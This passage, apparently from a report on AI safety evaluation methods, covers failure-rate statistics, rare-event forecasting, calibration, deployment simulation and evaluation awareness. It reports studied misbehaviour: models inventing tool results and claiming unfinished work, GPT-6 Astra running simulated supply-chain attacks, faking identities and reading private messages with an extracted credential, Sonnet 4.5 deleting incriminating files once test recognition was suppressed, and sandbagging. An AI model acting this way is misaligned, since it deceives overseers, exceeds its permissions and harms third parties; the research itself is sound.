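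A single failure can be evidence for a lower failure rate. In 520 prompts, a failure rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average and a rate of 0.5% would produce two or three, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate. If the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure is evidence for the higher rate, because it is 1.54 times as likely at that rate. But if the harm is severe enough that one instance matters, whether the model is capable of causing it matters more than how often it tends to, and no number of prompts without a failure can rule out the capability.

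### Separating safe models from unsafe ones

The failure rates in these formulas, like attack success rates, depend on the test as well as the model. Kaur therefore replaces p₁ with the chance that a testing procedure produces a failure in an unsafe model, and p₀ with the chance that it does so in a safe one.

If a team of attackers runs campaigns that succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. Matching that with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 clean results at the 0.1% rate. A second team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones, so its failure gives a ratio of only 0.10/0.15, or two-thirds. Five failed campaigns in a row give 0.13, which is weaker evidence than a single failure by the first team. The second team's successes are even weaker evidence, multiplying the odds of elevated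 risk by only 1.06, compared with 9 for the first team's.

The two teams have the same success rate against unsafe models, so that rate alone could not distinguish them. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and real ones are hard to obtain. Testers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the procedure on a model known to have the flaw, such as a model organism. To estimate the rate against acceptable models, they need a model already known to be acceptable, but whether a model is acceptable is usually what they are trying to establish.

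Kaur's results assume independent trials. An attacker who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. Even when the prompts are fixed, it can be unclear what counts as a trial. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that four of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts as a trial, the 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that the report omits the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The rate per response matters more for deployment because customers receive individual responses.

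The other assumption is that the scoring rule is fixed. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers as failures raises the failure rate, so the test needs fewer prompts, but the rate it measures then includes those borderline answers. If a judge catches only half of all failures, finding none in n prompts bounds the rate of detected failures at 3/n and the true rate at about 6/n.

Under these assumptions, Kaur calculates that 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds of elevated risk if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms rarer than that, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks.

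### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A pass-or-fail score discards information that could help predict rare failures. One query may produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and another once in a billion, but a tester who samples each once will probably record two passes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

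The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the highest flood in a century. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 at 10,000 and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is therefore 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%.

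Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They had a model write 100,000 queries on each topic, then split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. In the main experiments, they calculated the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer, because this takes much less computation than sampling thousands of responses.

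The average error in forecasting the riskiest query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the forecasts did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

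Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment closer to real use. The researchers sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword that indicated the behaviour. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably in part because the behaviour had to be common enough to appear in a few hundred samples. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would produce the behaviour more than half the time in 75% of cases.

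None of these experiments involved the billions of queries that a popular model receives. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, and the test and deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts lack uncertainty estimates and depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify three sources of error in the forecast. Random noise usually makes it too high. Curvature in what should be a straight line can push it either way. A rare kind of input that is missing from the test makes it too low, and no fit to the other inputs can correct for that. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none while a deployment of 891 usually contained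 at least one. They also forecast the chance that a reply to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word, and underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. They propose fine-tuning models to make their failures easier to forecast, but warn that this could also make the risk score a worse measure of safety.

Another approach is to make failures more common and then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing it, divided by the altered model's probability. If the altered model gives an answer with probability 1 in 10 and the original with probability 1 in 10,000, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This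 technique, called importance sampling, matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

Angell and colleagues also found that taking one response per prompt can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took one response to each. After 10,000 responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Wording also made a difference. For one request, the most harmful of 25 paraphrases raised another model's estimated probability of a harmful answer from below one in a million to 19%. The researchers then used their estimates to forecast the worst case on unseen queries, and the forecasts were good. But they had divided the paraphrases at random, so many of the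 "unseen" queries were rewordings of requests already in the test, and the experiment could not show how well the method works on a new kind of request.

The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids building an unsafe version by sampling more from partly written responses that seem to be heading towards a failure, but it still needs the model's internal signals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only prompts and responses. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, so that a one-in-100,000 event becomes five steps of one in ten. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6,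 produce excessively long responses. The prompts are artificial, however, and the estimated probabilities varied substantially with how the prompts were generated. The paper presents the results as a common reference for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

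## Predicting behaviour in use from behaviour in tests

One marker is the confidence a language model states in its answers, which testers can check against the correct answers. Developers can similarly forecast how often a new model will misbehave once people use it, then count how often it does.

### Stated confidence

Suppose the retailer's assistant says it is 80% sure that a warranty covers a cracked screen. The figure is useful to a customer only if about 80% of such answers turn out to be right. A model is calibrated if this holds at every level of confidence c:

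P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The table gives a worked example using 1,000 invented answers to warranty questions.

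| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 85% | 500 | 95% | 86% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 60% to 85% | 300 | 72% | 60% | 12 | 3.6 |
| Below 60% | 200 | 40% | 45% | 5 | 1.0 |

The ECE is 4.5 + 3.6 + 1.0, or 9.1 percentage points. The assistant is overconfident in the top two bins. In the bottom bin it looks slightly underconfident, but the standard error there is about 3.5 points, so that gap could easily be chance.

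A low ECE doesn't make the stated confidence informative. The assistant got 700 of the 1,000 answers right. If it had claimed 70% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but customers could not have used that confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. The constant 70% would have had an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting wrong answers, which is no better than chance. Testers therefore need to report the AUROC as well.

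Calibration also depends on the questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of very hard academic questions on which models state their confidence in each answer. When GPT-4o and o1 were tested at its launch, they got fewer than one answer in ten right, and their calibration errors were above 80 points on a measure similar to the ECE that squares the gaps. But the exam included only questions that leading models had already got wrong, so a large error was almost inevitable. The same models would look much better calibrated on ordinary questions.

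Some newer figures come from real use, but they are a cruder measure than the ECE. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to look for ChatGPT replies that presented uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. It flagged about 247 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and 244 from its predecessor, GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra concealed uncertainty less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work. These counts would probably miss sincere overconfidence, because neither the model's reply nor its reasoning would show any doubt.

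### Consistency

Testers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking for it, by repeating a question. Suppose the assistant answers a warranty question ten times, giving one answer seven times, another twice and a third once. The answers match in 22 of the 45 possible pairs of runs, so the consistency is 0.49. Testers can also treat the most common answer's 70% share as the model's confidence in that answer and check its calibration in the same way.

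Asking a question repeatedly in the same words tests only the randomness in a model's output. An assistant might answer "yes" all ten times it is asked "Does the warranty cover a cracked screen?" and "no" all ten times it is asked "My screen cracked, am I covered?". Either question alone would suggest perfect consistency. Angell and colleagues paraphrased a harmful request and found that wording can matter a great deal. Testers who vary the wording must keep the meaning the same, because otherwise a different answer may be correct.

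Inconsistency is stronger evidence of error than consistency is of accuracy. If an assistant gives two incompatible answers about the same warranty, at least one is wrong, but an assistant that gives the same answer every time may have learned the wrong policy.

### The evaluation gap

A model can be calibrated and consistent on test questions but behave differently with real users, a difference often called the evaluation gap. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, partly because models exploit loopholes in the tests and more often distinguish tests from real use. The report warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

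Williams and colleagues add two more ordinary reasons why tests may not predict behaviour in use. A set of tests may cover too few of the ways people use a model. Testers also tend to choose prompts that are difficult or likely to cause trouble, so the failure rate on those prompts has no fixed relation to the rate in use. Measuring calibration on *Humanity's Last Exam* has a similar problem.

### Simulating a deployment

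Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to narrow the gap by testing unreleased models on conversations that real users had already had. Their method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
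4. Have a grader count each known kind of misbehaviour, and freeze the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The retailer could do this with last month's customer conversations. Its testers would then have real examples of how angry customers write and which languages they mix, instead of having to guess.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hateful text or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data.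 They left out business customers and any conversation with an attached file, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

The forecasts were compared with two simpler methods. One assumes that a new model will misbehave at the same rate as the last one. The other, available for only nine of the content categories, uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

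This table gives the rates per 100,000 replies for five of the categories.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have completed work when it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
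| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The top row is the method's best result and the one closest to the retailer's worry about false refund claims. The simulation correctly predicted that this behaviour would roughly triple, while someone who assumed no change would have missed the increase.

### How good the forecasts were

A release decision may only require knowing whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. In 13 of the cases that both methods covered, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%), though the sample is small. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, for which its prompts had produced no failures in any model and so could not show a change. When smaller changes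 are included, the gap narrows to 20 of 27 against 16 of 27.

The forecast rates also correlated with the real ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

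The main statistical test scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the counts that later occurred. By this score, the simulation did better than the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but it showed no overall gain (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 steadier ones. Its forecast for the category in the fourth row of the table was much too low, and without that category the simulation would have had the better total score.

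Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the new forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before deployment. The March forecasts, which were made entirely before deployment, did not beat either simpler method by more than chance could explain.

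The team later found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. The published analysis corrects them, and the simulation still beats Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because they had already seen the outcomes.

### Why some forecasts missed

The largest error is in the last row of the table. GPT-5.4 passed off calculations as searches about 21 times as often as the simulation had predicted. The simulation had also predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose.

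To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. If it misbehaves at a different rate in those replies than in the original ones, the simulated environment must be the cause, because the users and conversations are the same. If GPT-5.4 behaves differently when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations than when it continues its own, the difference comes from the conversations.

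Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and has since fixed it.

Tools are harder to simulate. Suppose the retailer replays a conversation in which the old assistant issued a refund of £40. If the new assistant issues the same refund, the testers can give it the recorded response. If it first requests the customer's order history, there is no recorded response to give. Connecting the new assistant to the live refund system would supply one, but could also cause the mistakes that the test is meant to prevent.

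Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the missing responses. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model was shown a real continuation and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. This is good evidence of realism, although a better judge might still find differences.

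Users also change. The rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one deployment than between models. Updates to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this. A forecast based on recent conversations should still do better than one based on months of old ones. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use a feature that does not exist yet.

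The same grader labelled the simulated and the real replies, so if it misses some kind of lie, that lie is absent from both the forecast and the outcome, and the two still agree. A better simulation would not fix this. The grader also relied on the models' written reasoning to detect deception. The study therefore shows how well the simulation predicts what OpenAI's grader will flag. As with the heart drugs, stronger validation would need an outcome measured independently of the grader.

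The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Pretending to search while calculating first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit, run afterwards on simulated conversations, would have caught it before release. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. The researchers conclude that no new type of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming the audit never misses a type that appears at least ten times in the sample. Detecting rarer failures requires the methods for rare events.

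### Forecasts by outsiders

Everyone on the study worked for OpenAI, and they tested its models with its grader. They published several results that count against the method, which is reassuring, but outsiders cannot repeat the main analysis because they cannot see the data.

Outsiders could use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 published with their users' consent. They had each of three models write a new final reply for each of 100,000 chats. Forecasts based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. When comparing two models, the forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more often in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

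Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error on the deception categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain. All of these tests were on OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so its chats may be a poorer guide to how another company's model behaves. They also contain little of the long, tool-heavy work that agents now do.

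### Tests designed to provoke misbehaviour

Deployment simulation reveals little about situations that are rare in everyday use. Testers study these situations by constructing them and measuring how often the model misbehaves in them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in September 2026, when it compared GPT-6 Astra with earlier OpenAI models.

AISI gave the models difficult cybersecurity exercises. According to OpenAI, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. The models could keep working on the authorised target or tamper with outside software that other people depend on, which is called a supply-chain attack. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so no real system was at risk.

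Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers. GPT-5.5 completed none, but Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* notes that its result came from a smaller set of tests. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated.

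The comparison with Sol is informative because both models faced the same kind of situation. The 29.2% is not a forecast of how often Astra will attack anyone in ordinary use. That frequency depends on how often each situation arises as well as on what the model does in it:

rate in use = Σ P(situation) × P(behaviour | situation)

AISI estimated how often Astra attacks in one kind of situation, but nobody has published an estimate of how often that situation arises in use. If it arose in one task in a million, a 29.2% attack rate would mean about three attacks in ten million tasks. If it arose in one task in a thousand, the same rate would mean about three in ten thousand.

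The rate also changes with details of the test. OpenAI published figures from what appears to be an earlier round of the same evaluation, in which Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%. Real users' instructions vary far more than these two versions did.

AISI had also switched off the classifiers that are meant to block this kind of activity in normal use, so the rate describes the model without one of its main safeguards. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it may behave differently when it believes the targets are real.

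In a simulation of everyday work, the order of the two models was reversed. OpenAI used deployment simulation to replay 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 tasks for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). In one flagged task, Astra extracted a password-like credential from a running service and used it to read private messages without asking. The judge mistook Astra's simulated work for real work in 42.6% of comparisons, so the simulation was realistic but not perfectly so.

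The two results are compatible, because Astra may be the more careful model in routine coding but the more dangerous one when it is stuck on a hard cybersecurity problem and can get out onto the internet. A sample of office coding tasks would contain few such situations, if any, and a single average over all of a model's work would hide the difference.

Real incidents show that this behaviour can also happen outside simulations. OpenAI says that AISI based the evaluation on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one of its own cyber tests, run with open internet access, in which agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Such reports don't supply the missing probability either, because cyber tests deliberately put models in these situations.

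A buyer can sometimes estimate that probability from their own work. A security firm that runs Astra against difficult targets all day, with reduced safeguards and an open connection, would regularly encounter situations like AISI's and should take the 29.2% seriously. The retailer, whose assistant can only issue refunds and cancel orders, would learn much more by testing the assistant on last month's complaints.

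## When models recognise tests, and what behaviour cannot settle

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it treats the test as a simulation without consequences. This recognition, whether stated or internal, is called evaluation awareness. Researchers measure it by asking the model, searching its written reasoning and reading its activations, and the three methods can give very different results.

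### Asking the model

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, such as whether somebody would use the output or only score it. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC of these scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6.

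A question that mentions testing may make a model rate every transcript as more likely to be a test. AUROC depends only on how the transcripts are ranked, so it doesn't change if all the ratings rise equally, but the result is biased if they rise more for ambiguous real conversations than for obvious tests.

Some questions that worked well for one model performed near chance for another, and using the same set for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues therefore used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model. The scores were also biased by which model had written the replies in the real conversations. Every judging model rated Claude Opus 4.5's replies the most like real use, and the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, enough to change which models ranked as most aware. The pattern remained even when the judging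 model rewrote the last nine messages. This is a problem for deployment simulation, which keeps the old model's earlier replies.

Asking a model whether it is being tested measures whether it can recognise a test when prompted, but not whether it would do so unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, since a model that cannot tell when asked is unlikely to notice by itself. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

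### Searching the written reasoning

Testers can instead search a model's chain of thought for remarks such as "this might be a test". Such a remark shows that the model raised the possibility itself, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The rate of these remarks is therefore closer to a lower bound on how often the model recognises tests.

The measured rate of awareness also depends on the scoring rule. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts even hedged remarks as awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) told their automated judge to choose the lower category when in doubt. The same transcripts could produce quite different rates under the two rules.

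Models' stated awareness of being tested can rise during training. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. They were studying how to reduce scheming, which *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) defines as pursuing misaligned goals while hiding them. Li and colleagues cite an increase from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If misbehaviour falls during a run like this, the model may have improved or only become better at spotting tests.

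A model can be good at recognising tests even if it rarely mentions that it might be in one. The newest figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, which includes results from AISI's tests of whether the model would sabotage safety research. Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of ordinary runs, and in 2.8% of runs that began partway through an act of sabotage. AISI attributes the low rates mainly to new methods of making the tests realistic. But when AISI showed the model real deployment data paired with a synthetic imitation, it identified which was which 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Claude Mythos 5 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.7.

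Anthropic reports significantly more stated awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, than in earlier models. Zvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found more stated awareness in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7, but that data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model talked so often about being tested.

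### Reading the activations

A model's activations could reveal that it recognises a test even when its output never mentions one. Heidari and colleagues looked for such a signal in six openly available models. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activations between the two as a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. At the best layer of each model, the score separated real chats from MASK's honesty tests with an AUROC above 0.7. At some layers of two models, it did worse than chance.

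The judge found no stated awareness of testing in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. Across prompts, the correlation between the internal score and the stated one never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. Yet when the researchers pushed the activations of four models towards the "evaluator" end, stated awareness rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can influence what a model writes about tests, but it barely predicts which prompts will make the model mention them.

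The AUROC may overstate how well the models recognise tests. MASK's prompts differ from ordinary chats in topic, length and tone, so a direction that tracked formal writing might also separate the two. Comparing the AUROC with those of random directions does not rule this out.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. In one task, the model was checking expenses and noticed that two rules charged the same receipt twice. Nothing in the prompt mentioned grading, but the tool's output included "maybe the grader is lenient". The model reported the double-counted total without the note it had planned to add. Anthropic ran this analysis largely on an early version of the model, and only on transcripts that its monitors had already flagged, so the example doesn't show how common such thoughts are. It also doesn't show that the thought about a grader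 caused the omission. Testing that would require changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it called the model its most aligned yet. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model, could not rule out that its low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

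Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment on this question. Researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent being in a test. Ten were features, which are directions extracted by a separate program, and researchers had given them labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then pushed the activations away from one direction at a time, at every word, while the model took tests that gave it a chance to misbehave.

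| Test | Stated awareness, normal model | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with an apparently unobserved chance to misbehave | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Scenarios involving financial crime | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In one scenario, just before a compliance check, the model could delete files that incriminated it. It normally refused, but with one direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The normal model had not mentioned a test in this case, which suggests that unstated awareness of being tested had affected its behaviour.

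As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This produced no misaligned actions in the 100 scenarios, so the misbehaviour was probably not just the result of damaging the model. The control is weaker for the four prompt-based directions, whose strength the researchers did not match. They also tuned the strengths to get the largest effects possible without making the output incoherent. The 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, most of which were between 0 and 5%, so it probably exaggerates the typical effect.

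With its recognition of tests suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 still did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios and in over 40% of the sabotage tests. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to this suppression, and in some cases did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that training had also improved it in other ways.

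Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models. In Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. In April 2026, Anthropic found a slightly larger effect on deception and important omissions in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, but still called it modest. It also described the behavioural effects of evaluation awareness in Sonnet 5 as modest.

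These results have two plausible readings. The model may behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, and would behave worse in real use. Or suspicion may be part of how it recognises wrongdoing, and a model that cannot represent "fake or suspicious content" might fail to notice a forged invoice from a real criminal. In that case, suppression removes an ability the model would still have in deployment, and the test exaggerates the danger. Anthropic raised this second possibility for Opus 4.6, and Zvi replied that it should not be hard to test. One way would be to suppress the same directions while the model handles recorded real requests, some of them fraudulent. If it then missed more of the fraud, that would support the second reading.

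Attempts to suppress a model's recognition of tests can also fail to remove it. Zvi reports that suppression made Opus 4.6 mention tests less but, in at least some conditions, had little effect on its unstated awareness of them. If the model's behaviour did not change in such a case, that would tell us little about how it behaves when it believes a situation is real.

### Sandbagging

A model that recognises a test can also deliberately underperform on it, which is called sandbagging. For example, a model that could help make a weapon might give wrong answers so that its developer will release it with fewer restrictions. If a model might be sandbagging, even repeated failure is weak evidence that it lacks a capability.

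Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 850 transcripts from tests of Opus 5's dangerous capabilities: 500 on chemical and biological weapons, 200 on cyberattacks and 150 on AI research. An automated grader rated each transcript for signs of sandbagging or other strange behaviour, and scored 18 above the lowest level of concern. In 16 of these, the model found a way to get a higher score but decided that using it would be cheating. Declining to cheat lowers the score, but most testers would welcome it. In another, the model noticed limitations in an answer about evading checks on DNA orders and decided to "mention nothing about it". In the last, it announced one method and used another. Anthropic concluded that sandbagging had not affected the results.

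If none of the 18 counts as sandbagging, the 3/n rule gives upper bounds of 0.6%, 1.5% and 2% for the three groups. These bounds apply only to sandbagging that the grader could recognise in text. A model that deliberately chose a wrong answer without saying so would look like a model that did not know the right one. Testers could measure how much the grader misses by giving it transcripts from a model organism trained to underperform.

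### Two assistants that pass the same tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that behavioural tests have a limit that better scoring cannot remove. Suppose the retailer's testers are choosing between two assistants, and they stage conversations using new customer accounts with no purchase history.

| When a refund fails | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
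| The account has no purchase history | Reports the failure | Reports the failure |
| The account has a purchase history | Reports the failure | Claims that the refund went through |

Both assistants pass every test. Since each was certain to pass, the likelihood ratio is 1, so ten thousand more conversations of the same kind would not help the testers tell them apart.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem generalises this example. It applies when the tests cover a finite set of situations, a model's behaviour can depend on cues associated with testing, and two possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. Under these conditions, the tester cannot tell which of the two models they have from tests limited to those situations.

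The proof is short because the last assumption contains most of the conclusion. The proof doesn't depend on evaluation awareness. Two assistants that behaved differently only on orders above £10,000 would be just as hard to tell apart using tests with no such orders. Awareness makes the problem worse because the untested situations could then include all real use instead of a small part of it.

The paper illustrates the problem with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In testing, guardrails always mark the safe route. The first agent avoids lava everywhere, while the second takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees too few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When half the layouts lacked guardrails, the rates were 0.024% for the first and 48.4% for the second.

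Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output "refuse" after an instruction that signalled a test and "comply" after one that signalled deployment. It did so perfectly on new prompts. But when the instructions were reworded with the same meaning, it gave the intended output only 15.9% of the time, and two-thirds of its outputs contained neither label. It output "comply" for only one of 1,440 reworded deployment instructions. The experiment proves that such a model can exist, which is all Santos-Grueiro claims. But this model's behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, so testers who varied their wording would have noticed that something was wrong.

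### What the theorem leaves open

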